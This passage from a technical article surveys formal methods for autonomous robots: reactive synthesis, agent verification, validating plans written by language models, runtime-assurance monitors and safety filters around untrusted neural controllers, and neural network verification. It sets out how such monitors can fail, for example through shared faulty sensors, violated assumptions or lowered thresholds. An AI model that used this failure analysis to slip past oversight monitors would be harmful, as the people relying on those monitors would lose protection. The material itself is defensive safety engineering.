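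To find a strategy that never breaks a safety rule, the algorithm starts with the states in which no rule is broken. It removes each state from which the environment can force the game out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states are the safe set of the game. To find a strategy that reaches a goal, the algorithm works backwards from the goal, collecting the states from which the controller can force a visit within one turn, then two, and so on. If there are several recurring goals, the controller must also be able to reach the next one after each visit.

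In this game, the environment can win by keeping the door shut forever. The designer could rule this out by assuming that the door is open again and again:

**G F** DoorOpen → (**G F** Storeroom ∧ **G F** Dock ∧ **G** ¬HitDoor)

Now the controller has a winning strategy, which is to wait at the door and go through when it is open. This works because the robot can cross in a single turn, before the door can close on it. The single-turn crossing is also an assumption, but it is part of the rules of the game, not the formula.

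### The cost of synthesis

Synthesis for arbitrary LTL formulas takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so the running time can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. This is about 4 billion when n is 5 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6.

Engineers often use a restricted form of LTL called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, then the controller provides these guarantees". The assumptions and guarantees can include conditions that must hold at the start, at every step, or infinitely often. The door mission fits this form. *Spectra* (2019), which describes a language for writing such specifications, reports that GR(1) covers most of the well-known LTL patterns.

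*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) gives a running time quadratic in the size of the game. But the game can be enormous, because each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Twenty such facts allow about a million states, and thirty allow about a billion.

Designers therefore often run synthesis before the robot starts work. In *Near-Optimal Reactive Synthesis Incorporating Runtime Information*, Bharadwaj, Vinod and colleagues (2020) give the example of a service robot that must keep returning to a person without letting its battery run out. They compute several winning strategies in advance, each suited to a different guess about where the person is, and the robot switches between them as it learns more. It may switch only after it has visited every recurring goal under its current strategy, and only in a state from which the new strategy can win. Without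 the first condition, the robot could keep changing strategies and never reach the person.

Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) present another way to reduce the computation in *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers*. They build a general controller from the specification alone and label each possible move with a condition on how the machine will behave. They then check those conditions against a particular machine to choose the controller's moves. In their experiments, this scaled better than the standard method when the machine's model was large, and the general controller can be reused if the model changes.

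### What an "unrealizable" verdict means

A specification is unrealizable if no controller can satisfy it in every environment the assumptions allow. The job may still be possible in practice. The synthesis tool can produce a counter-strategy, which is a strategy the environment can use to defeat any controller. For the original door mission, the counter-strategy is to keep the door shut.

Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, observe that a specification is often unrealizable because it lacks an assumption about the environment. Their algorithm uses the counter-strategy to suggest assumptions that would rule it out. If the specification is still unrealizable after the designer adds one, the tool can compute a new counter-strategy and try again. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) describes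 this process.

These methods find assumptions that would be sufficient, but they can't check whether they are true. "The door is always open" would make the door mission realizable just as well as "the door is open again and again", but it is probably false in a working warehouse. If no realistic assumption is sufficient, the designer has to change the mission or the robot, for example by giving the robot a way to open the door.

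### Correct but useless

An "if… then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A controller can therefore satisfy its specification without doing its job.

If somebody locks the warehouse door for good, the robot waits in front of it forever. This behaviour satisfies the formula because the door is not open again and again. The robot won't ram the door, because its controller can never be certain that the door will stay shut. If the robot rammed the door and the door later began opening again, the controller would have broken the specification.

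A false safety assumption can do more damage. Suppose the designer also assumed that nobody ever leaves a box in the doorway. The first box makes that assumption permanently false, even if somebody moves the box a minute later. From then on the formula places no requirements on the controller, which could ram the door and still satisfy the formula. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that a controller may behave arbitrarily once the environment has broken an assumption. It describes a way to learn weaker assumptions that fit what happened, then find guarantees that a controller can still meet. In its case studies, this worked better than deleting the broken assumptions and the guarantees that had become impossible.

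Contradictory assumptions are worse still, because no environment can satisfy them and so every controller counts as correct.

A controller may even make an assumption false itself. If the robot parks against the door and holds it shut, it satisfies the formula without going anywhere. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) discusses ways to exclude such solutions. The strictest requires that the controller never prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions. GR(1) synthesis commonly uses a weaker rule, under which the controller must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. Under that rule, the robot can ram the door only after the first box appears.

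### Proving that an agent chooses correctly

Many robots make their high-level decisions using a program written by hand. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and others have developed ways to verify such programs when they are belief-desire-intention agents. The beliefs of such an agent are entries in its memory that represent the current situation, and its rules determine what it does when those entries change. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between explicit rules and machine learning as a trade-off, because explicit rules are often easier to understand and verify but machine learning typically scales better.

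*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applied this approach to a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Unverified navigation software drives the robot, and a separate agent can stop it. The agent's only rule is that if it believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it sends a stop command and records the belief that the robot has stopped. It forms the "too close" belief when a laser scanner reads below 5 centimetres.

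They used a model checker that runs the agent program itself through its possible behaviours, with simulated beliefs in place of sensor data. It verified this property:

**G** (agent believes it is too close → **F** agent believes it has stopped)

This is weaker than the original requirement that the robot must stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. The model checker can't express explicit time limits, so "immediately" became "eventually", and an agent that waited an hour before stopping would satisfy the verified property.

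The property also refers to the agent's beliefs, both in its condition and in the result it requires. If the scanner misses an obstacle, the agent never comes to believe that it is too close, so the property requires nothing. Because the agent records that it has stopped as soon as it sends the command, the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning. The property also doesn't mention speed. By the stopping-distance formula given earlier, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² cannot stop within 5 centimetres from any speed above about 0.45 metres per second, however quickly the agent reacts.

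The property, like a GR(1) formula, holds trivially if its "if" part is never true, so the simulated environment must sometimes give the agent the belief that it is too close. The environment code printed in *Safe-ROS* generates only the belief that the robot has stopped, so a reader cannot confirm from that code alone that the check tested the rule.

Benjumea and colleagues also verified a model of the program that passes commands to the wheels. They proved that it replaces every movement command with zero velocity after a stop request, and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The proof covers a version written in the verification language Dafny, but the robot runs a Python version.

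Benjumea and colleagues tested the complete robot in simulation and in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved while it was driving. It stopped in every laboratory case where it detected an obstacle within the limit. They make clear that they proved the agent's decision rule in a model but only tested the whole robot. They also point out that a robot may be unsafe where it stops, for example beside a hazard.

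They acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could replace this one-rule agent. The method would be more useful for agents with many interacting rules, such as one that must guide the robot back to a door, because people could easily overlook a combination of beliefs that leads the agent to the wrong choice.

### Plans from language models

A language model can write a plan that looks convincing but doesn't work. A validator can reject every plan that fails, so people can use the model without trusting it.

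Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested how often language models produce valid plans. They created 360 new problems in eight domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model received the PDDL files, two examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and had one attempt at each problem without tools. VAL checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

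| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the second version of the test, random strings replaced all the meaningful names, so that names like "drive" or "truck" could not help the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems than in the first version. The models can also write very long valid plans. One from GPT-5 had 1,729 steps, far too many to check comfortably by hand.

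Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 problems with normal names. With a validator, such failures waste time and computing power, but the robot never carries out the faulty plan. A failure doesn't show that the problem has no solution. The models also used far more computing power than the conventional planners.

### Errors that the checker cannot see

Corrêa and colleagues gave the models a formal problem that was correct by definition. A robot's user is more likely to give an instruction in English, which then has to be translated into a formal goal. If the translation is wrong, the validator checks the plan against the wrong goal.

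Suppose the user tells the robot, "Take the crate to the dock and shut the door behind you." If the translation leaves out the door, the three-step plan passes the check and the robot leaves the door open. The crate example allows for several such errors:

| Error | Does a plan validator catch it? |
|---|---|
| The plan drives through a closed door | Yes, a precondition fails |
| The plan ends with the crate still in the gripper | Yes, the goal does not hold |
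| The translation omits "shut the door" | No |
| The system links "the crate" to the wrong crate | No |
| The model lists the door as open when it is really shut | No |

Some errors come from ambiguity in the instruction. "Once you have the crate, stay out of the office" could mean that the robot must stay out forever after picking up the crate, or only while holding it. In LTL these are **G** (Holding → **G** ¬Office) and **G** (Holding → ¬Office). Both are well-formed, and a planner can prove that its plan satisfies whichever one it receives.

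The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) shows that translations can be well-formed far more often than they are correct. Language models wrote valid PDDL more than 96% of the time, but on the Planetarium benchmark their PDDL had the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. For LTL, accuracy was 86.11% when the system could resolve ambiguities with the user and 44.4% when it could not. The PDDL and LTL figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which language is easier to translate into.

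*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models using Planetarium and found that most struggled to produce fully correct translations. Newer models may do better. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six newer models on goals that video game testers had written informally. They report significant progress and attribute occasional failures to ambiguous language and to limits in how the formal model represents the game.

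Planetarium can measure correctness because it has a reference translation for every instruction. *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that Planetarium covers only three standard domains, with the available actions already defined. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes a test of the whole process, in which the system sees only an English description and a validator checks its plan against a hidden formal model. The validator can therefore also catch misunderstandings of the English, but only because somebody wrote the correct formal model first. A robot with a new instruction has no such model to check against, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes as a circular problem.

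Several methods reduce the risk without solving that problem. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes systems that break an instruction into smaller questions, estimate how reliable each answer is and ask for help when an answer isn't reliable enough. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a planner that lets users inspect the translated formula and the objects it refers to, so they can notice if the robot has chosen the wrong crate. LIMP's proof of correctness applies only to that formula, those objects and the modelled actions.

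Another option, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* proposes for further research, is to translate the same instruction twice and have a model checker look for a behaviour that satisfies one translation but not the other. For the office instruction, the checker could find a case where the robot puts down the crate and then enters the office. The user can say whether that should be allowed without reading any logic. The comparison will not reveal a mistake that both translations share.

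## How can a proven safeguard protect a system whose main controller is unproven?

A validator can reject a bad plan before the robot moves, but a controller that picks a new command twenty times a second never produces a finished plan to check. If the controller is a large neural network, engineers may also be unable to prove anything useful about the commands it will pick. They can still add a trusted monitor that checks each command before it reaches the motors, and overrides or corrects the untrusted controller during operation. This design is called runtime assurance. The agent that stops the nuclear-inspection robot is a small example.

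Hobbs and colleagues describe the safeguard as a function that takes the machine's state and the main controller's chosen command, and outputs the command the machine carries out. If the chosen command is safe, the function outputs it unchanged. The main controller can be a neural network, complicated conventional software or a person, such as the pilot of an F-16 with the ground-collision avoidance system Auto GCAS.

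This function doesn't include the main controller's inner workings, so a proof about the function's output doesn't need to cover them. The proof gets no harder as the main controller gets more complicated, and engineers don't have to repeat it each time they retrain a network.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture is a common form of runtime assurance. It adds a monitor, a switch and a backup controller to the main controller, and it repeats these steps:

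1. The main controller chooses a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would lead to by the next check.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the switch passes the command to the machine.
4. If not, the switch passes on the backup controller's command instead.

Suppose the machine starts in the safe set, and the backup controller can keep it there from any state in the set. At each step, either the monitor has checked that the main controller's command leads to a state in the set, or the backup controller takes over and keeps the machine there. In the model, the machine therefore stays safe even if the main controller chooses the most dangerous command every time. The argument covers only safety, so the machine might not get any work done.

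The monitor must be able to check whether a state is in the safe set. For a simple machine, engineers can work out a formula for this in advance, as with the car and the wall.

For a more complicated machine, the monitor can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted state. It accepts the command if the simulated machine breaks no rule and ends in a condition it can safely maintain, such as a car at rest or an aeroplane circling in clear air. This takes more computing power during operation, and the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a simulation checks only a finite number of instants, so it doesn't strictly prove that the machine is safe between them. Engineers can use smaller time steps or add a margin that covers the gaps.

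Simulation can remove the need to prove the backup controller safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The backup controller proposes a way to reach safety, and the monitor checks the proposal by simulating it. If a later proposal fails the check, the machine can follow the last one that passed. Mehmood and colleagues proved this architecture safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevent collisions within groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. The simulation still relies on a model of the aircraft, so an error in that model can let a bad proposal through.

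### NASA's machine-checked rule

Real monitors check at intervals, and the system can change between checks. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems) includes this delay in a general proof about Simplex systems. Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA (2024) wrote the proof in the theorem prover PVS. Their monitor checks the system at least once every τ seconds.

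To use the rule, an engineer writes down three conditions. The safety requirement must always hold. The switching condition must hold for the main controller to stay in charge. The carry-over condition describes states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe. The rule then says that the whole system is always safe if the engineer can prove the following:

- The system starts in a safe state in which the switching condition or the carry-over condition holds.
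- While the monitored main controller runs between checks, the system stays safe. If the switching condition fails during that time, the carry-over condition holds.
- From any state that satisfies the carry-over condition, the backup controller keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

Most of the difficulty is in bounding how far the main controller, a black box, could move the aircraft in the τ seconds between checks. In the NASA examples, this bound comes from limits on speed or acceleration, which the engineer can often get from the motors and the airframe without looking at the software. If the aircraft can exceed those limits, for example in a strong tailwind, the proof no longer covers it.

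### One drone following another

In one example from Slagel and colleagues, a drone with an unproven controller follows another drone in a straight line and must stay more than a distance D behind it. Nobody controls the leader, but both drones always fly between a minimum and a maximum speed. The backup controller slows the follower to the minimum speed.

Suppose the speeds range from 5 to 20 m/s, the follower can brake at 3 m/s², and the monitor checks the gap every 0.5 seconds. In the worst case, the leader flies at 5 m/s and the follower at 20 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 15 metres every second. The gap is also just large enough at one check, so the monitor doesn't detect the problem until the next.

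| Stage | Closing speed | Duration | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next check | 15 m/s | 0.5 s | 7.5 m |
| Braking to 5 m/s | 15 m/s, falling steadily to 0 | 5 s | 37.5 m |

The gap can shrink by 45 metres in total, so the main controller may stay in charge only while the gap exceeds D + 45 metres. A gap larger than this at one check is still larger than D + 37.5 metres at the next, which leaves the backup controller enough room to brake. If D is 10 metres, the backup controller takes over when the gap is 55 metres or less.

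The draft of the paper on NASA's website has a different formula for this margin. With the same figures, it gives about 37.1 metres, which is too small and would leave the follower 7.9 metres inside the minimum gap in the worst case. The printed margin also shrinks as the time between checks grows, when it should increase. PVS checks its own source files, not the printed paper, so the mistake may be only in the printing. Anyone using the threshold should take it from the PVS source and check it against a calculation like the one above.

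To complete the proof, Slagel and colleagues also had to limit the time between checks, τ, to at most the difference between the maximum and minimum speeds divided by the braking rate. That limit is 5 seconds here, so checking every half-second is well within it. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (2024), they write that the proof process was also crucial in discovering how often the monitor had to check in a simpler system, a vehicle that must brake before a wall. An engineer can use such a limit to choose a sensor.

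A backup controller doesn't have to brake. In another of the NASA examples, two drones fly towards each other along the same line, and the backup controller moves one of them sideways. The drones must always be more than D apart either along the line or across it. The sidestep has to begin while they are still at least this far apart:

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

Here V is the maximum speed and A the sideways acceleration. With D at 24 metres, V at 20 m/s, A at 3 m/s² and τ at 0.5 seconds, the sidestep takes 4 seconds. The drones can approach each other at 40 m/s for 4.5 seconds, so the sidestep must begin when they are at least 204 metres apart. This assumes that the other drone keeps to its line.

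Once the drones have passed, the main controller can take over again. Slagel and colleagues proved a second rule for systems that hand control back. It also requires the switching condition to hold when the backup controller gives up control. They proved another rule for showing that the system can recover after the switching condition fails, but it establishes only that some run of the model recovers, not that every run does.

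All these results are proofs about models. Slagel and colleagues say they don't address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in industrial systems.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch can be abrupt. A car might drive normally until the last moment and then brake as hard as it can. If the switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the main controller may drive back towards it, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly. This is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out the brakes. Some designs therefore keep the backup controller in control until a separate release condition holds.

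A safety filter intervenes more gradually, by changing a command as little as possible to keep the machine in its safe set. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive rate constant. This lets h fall quickly when it is large but more slowly as it approaches zero. At the edge of the set, h is not allowed to fall at all, so the machine can't leave.

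For a car heading towards a wall, we can use the distance left after braking:

h = d − v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the braking rate the car can count on. If the car accelerates at a rate a, the distance to the wall shrinks at v and the braking distance grows at va/b. So dh/dt is −v − va/b, and the condition becomes

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

Suppose the car is travelling at 8 m/s, b is 4 m/s² and γ is 0.5 per second. The braking distance is then 8 metres.

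| Distance to wall | h | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 32 m | Acceleration of up to 4 m/s² |
| 24 m | 16 m | Constant speed or braking |
| 20 m | 12 m | Braking of at least 1 m/s² |
| 8 m | 0 m | Braking of at least 4 m/s² |

If the main controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the wall is 40 metres away, the filter passes the command unchanged. At 20 metres, it replaces the same command with braking at 1 m/s², the nearest permitted value. If the main controller is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter does nothing. For a machine with several motors, finding the nearest permitted command usually means solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

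The value of γ determines how early the filter intervenes. With γ at 1 per second, the filter would still allow the car to accelerate at 2 m/s² from 20 metres away. A larger γ gives the main controller more freedom but makes the later braking harder.

To prove that the filter works, the engineer must show that a permitted command exists for every state in the safe set. In this example, the filter never requires more than 4 m/s² of braking while h is at least zero, so a permitted command always exists if the car's brakes can deliver that much. If the road might slope, the filter must satisfy the condition for the steepest slope in the model, and b must be a braking rate that the car can still achieve on that slope. The condition must also hold continuously, so a filter that updates its command only at intervals needs an extra margin, as the NASA monitor does.

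Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people anywhere submit MATLAB or Python code to control a group of small robots. The staff could not realistically verify every program in advance, so they treat each one as a black box and use a barrier filter of this kind to stop the robots from colliding.

### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Designers can penalize unsafe actions, but it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be, and a controller trained this way can still choose a dangerous action. A shield is a runtime assurance mechanism that overrides such actions. Using a shield during training lets a physical robot experiment without damaging itself.

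If the model has a finite number of states, designers can compute the safe set as in reactive synthesis. The shield then blocks any action that might lead out of that set and lets the learner choose among the rest. Hobbs and colleagues say that researchers are still working out how best to include a shield in training. For example, when the robot carries out the shield's action instead of the learner's, the designer has to decide which of the two the learner should learn from.

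A shield's safety guarantee depends on the proof behind it. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that some shields rely on barrier functions that nobody has formally verified, so those shields have no guarantee of correctness. It also describes a method that verifies a controller in advance to find the regions where the controller needs a shield.

### Monitors derived from proofs

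An engineer who has proved a model safe can derive a monitor from the proof. The ModelPlex method does this by turning the model into a test that a computer can run at each step. The test checks whether the controller and the machine are behaving as the model allows.

In the model used for the stopping-distance proof, the ground robot moving at 1 m/s on a dry floor may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is more than 0.33 metres away. If unproven navigation software commands the robot to accelerate when a crate is 0.30 metres away, the monitor checks the command against the model, rejects it and makes the robot brake. The safety proof therefore still applies, although nobody has proved anything about the navigation software.

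The monitor can also compare the robot's motion with the model. Braking at 2 m/s² should reduce the robot's speed by 0.1 m/s in one 0.05-second cycle. On the wet floor, the speed falls by only 0.05 m/s, so the monitor can detect that the model is wrong. But in the earlier example, the robot was already braking as hard as it could when the mismatch appeared, so the monitor would have reported the problem without preventing the crash. To prevent a crash, the test has to detect the mismatch while the robot still has room to respond.

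*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool, VeriPhy, that compiles these monitors and their fallback actions into machine code, with a chain of proofs connecting the code to the model. The original proof uses symbols for quantities such as delays and tolerances, so engineers can often generate a monitor for a new robot by changing the numbers, without a new proof.

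### Filters around learned robot policies

Recent experiments have put safety filters around vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) applies a barrier filter to a policy called π0.5. The filter models the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and the object the robot must avoid as a sixth. A camera tracks the object, and the filter adjusts each command to keep the arm's ellipsoids away from it.

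In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%. A collision here means any disturbance of the object of more than about a millimetre. The share of runs in which the robot touched the object fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. The policy completed its task in 62.93% of runs without the filter and 61.38% with it, but the share completed without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. Agarwal also tested a physical arm, with 16 runs in each condition.

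*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes another filter, which covers the robot's whole body and anything it is holding. It uses depth sensors to map the free space around the robot, then solves Poisson's equation to get its barrier function, a smooth function that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in the free space between them. On a simulated benchmark, the filter raised the rate of collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. The filter also ran on a physical arm, with moving obstacles and people interfering.

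*SAGE* (2026) reports a clearer loss of performance in tests with robots that carry a load together. A barrier filter almost eliminated collisions but lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points. Training the robots with methods designed to work with the filter more than made up for this loss, raising the success rate to 71.0%. Collisions also fell further, occurring in 0.5 of every thousand steps.

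| Test | Collisions: no filter | Collisions: filter | Tasks completed: no filter | Tasks completed: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, simulated arm | 65.62% of runs | 27.27% of runs | 62.93% | 61.38% |
| Agarwal, physical arm | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulated arm | 76.9% of runs | 8.8% of runs | Fewer | More |
| *SAGE*, before the new training | 127.5 steps per thousand | 1.9 steps per thousand | 67.3% | 59.3% |

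The tests show that a filter need not reduce performance much, partly because collisions often make a robot fail at its task anyway. They used different tasks and definitions, so we can't tell from them which filter is best.

None of the filters eliminated collisions, although a barrier filter is mathematically guaranteed to keep the machine in its safe set. Agarwal explains this by listing the assumptions behind the guarantee. The object must be stationary, the filter must know all positions and shapes exactly, the arm must start in a safe state, and a permitted command must always exist and take effect continuously. The real system only approximates these conditions, so Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a proof.

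Better cameras alone would not fix this. In one simulated condition, the filter reduced the collision rate from 45.99% to 22.44%. When Agarwal gave the filter the object's exact shape and movement, the rate was still 18.43%. Several other approximations remained. For example, the filter doesn't cover the elbow or upper arm, and it only estimates how each part of the arm will move in response to a command.

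The guarantee from Wilkinson and colleagues also holds only if the sensors supply an outline that fully contains every obstacle. An object being picked up starts outside the safe set, because it is touching a table when the robot grasps it. The filter is designed to move the object into the set, but the guarantee that it will stay there doesn't apply until it arrives.

Other researchers train the filter itself. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes learned filters that follow safety rules written in ordinary language. The filters reduced collisions, but collision rates on two tasks were still between 46% and 72% when the filters worked from camera images. A learned filter can handle rules that are hard to write as a formula, but it lacks the proof that would justify trusting it over the main controller.

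### When there is no safe command

Runtime assurance requires a safe state that the backup controller can reach. A delivery robot can usually stop, but stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing and impossible for an aeroplane in flight. Slagel and colleagues give an example of a fixed-wing aircraft that must stay inside a circular area. The backup controller turns the aircraft until it faces the centre and then flies it there. The proof holds only if the region where the main controller is in charge is surrounded by a ring of spare airspace. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft can fly between checks plus twice its largest turning radius. If the aircraft can fly 10 metres between checks and its largest turning radius is 100 metres, the ring must be at least 210 metres wide.

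Sometimes no backup controller can guarantee safety indefinitely. For example, if a faster vehicle is trying to hit the robot, there may be no state from which the robot can avoid it forever. The designer then has to assume something about the other vehicle or accept a guarantee that lasts for a limited time.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the car that is 20 metres from the wall has a lorry close behind it. The rule about the wall requires braking of at least 1 m/s², but a rule about the lorry limits braking to 0.5 m/s². The car could obey either rule alone, but not both. A safe set calculated for the two rules together would exclude this state, so the car would have slowed earlier. However, such a set is harder to calculate, and adding another rule means calculating it again.

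Aircraft designers face the same choice. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that has a separate safeguard for each danger and responds to the most urgent danger first. This design is easier to verify and extend, but the aircraft might leave its permitted airspace while avoiding the ground. An integrated design can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both problems, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

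Designers must also decide what the filter will do if it finds no permitted command. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for this case. Agarwal's filter instead records the failure and lets the policy's original command through, so the arm loses its protection when the constraints are hardest to satisfy.

### Shared sensors and unnecessary interventions

The proof assumes that the monitor has the machine's correct state. If the monitor uses the same faulty sensor as the main controller, they can both make the same mistake. For example, if the sensor reports that the wall is 40 metres away when it is 20, the filter will permit acceleration at 4 m/s² when it should require braking. On Agarwal's physical arm, one camera supplied images to both the policy and the filter. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, the system misidentified the object to avoid, so the filter protected the wrong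 one.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are within a reasonable range. These checks can catch a dead sensor or an impossible value, but they would miss a false reading of 40 metres to a wall, because that distance is plausible. A second sensor of a different kind would be more likely to reveal the error. The designer also has to decide what happens after a check fails, because a monitor without a trustworthy sensor can't determine which command is safe.

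A safeguard can also work as designed and still prevent the machine from doing its job. In Agarwal's tests with stationary objects, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the object but failed at its task rose from 1.50% to 21.94% with one version of the filter. The policy chooses ten actions at a time and doesn't receive the filter's corrections until it chooses the next ten, so it can keep directing the robot towards a place that the filter won't let it enter.

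The designer can reduce unnecessary interventions by enlarging the safe set or checking more often. If the following drone's monitor checked the gap every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.5, the margin would fall from 45 metres to 39. Lowering the threshold without making either change would also reduce interventions, but the proof would no longer hold. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues note that a lift door should almost never miss a person in the way, even if it sometimes reopens for nothing, because people can take the stairs. False alarms are a more serious problem in an aircraft, where an unnecessary manoeuvre can interrupt the mission.

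### When to leave it out

Runtime assurance adds cost, testing and more parts that can fail or come under cyberattack. Engineers must also verify the monitor, switch and backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using it if a simple controller can do the job, if ordinary simulation and testing provide enough confidence, or if engineers can exhaustively verify the main controller, which is sometimes possible even for a neural network. It may also be unnecessary if a failure would endanger neither people nor the mission.

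They also warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. The proof may cover a controller that always chooses the worst command, but such a controller would keep the machine at the edge of its safe set, where even a small error in the model could cause an accident.

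## Can a neural network in the control loop itself be proved safe?

Runtime assurance protects a machine without proving anything about the neural network that controls it. Engineers can also try to prove the network itself safe. For some small networks whose inputs are a few numbers, such as distances and speeds, they can now prove that a model of the whole closed loop is safe. They can prove much less about networks that take camera images as input.

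### What a network verifier decides

A network verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and decides whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. If one does, the verifier returns it as a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier has proved that no input in the region produces a forbidden output.

Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Suppose x is a robot's sideways distance from the centre of its path, between −1 and 1 metres, and a network with two neurons calculates

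a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b

The output y must never exceed 1.5. The simplest check is to calculate a range for each neuron. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows a and b to both be 1, which can't happen.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x is zero or more, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.5.

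Each neuron that might be on or off doubles the number of cases, so n such neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the verification problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any instance of a well-known hard logic puzzle into a question about a ReLU network. Few computer scientists therefore expect anyone to find a method that is fast on every network.

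Verifiers can usually avoid most of the cases. A neuron whose total is positive for the whole input region needs no split. Straight-line bounds also help because they preserve how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and proves that y is at most 1 without any splitting.

In larger networks the straight-line bounds become loose too. The verifier then splits a neuron or divides the input region, calculates new bounds for each part, and repeats this wherever the proof still fails. This method is called branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in this annual contest combine branch and bound with straight-line bounds calculated on graphics processors.

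### What Reluplex proved about single decisions

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the distance and direction of another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, both speeds, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and its previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed).

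An early design looked up the advisory in a table that needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 networks to replace the table. Each had 300 ReLU neurons, and together they took up less than 3 megabytes.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the output is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. These proofs took about 7.8 hours in total. For one network, they proved that the advisory is a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex timed out on some other checks. It also found an input for which one network's advisory was inconsistent with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

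Those running times are now out of date. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### What happened when the aircraft moved

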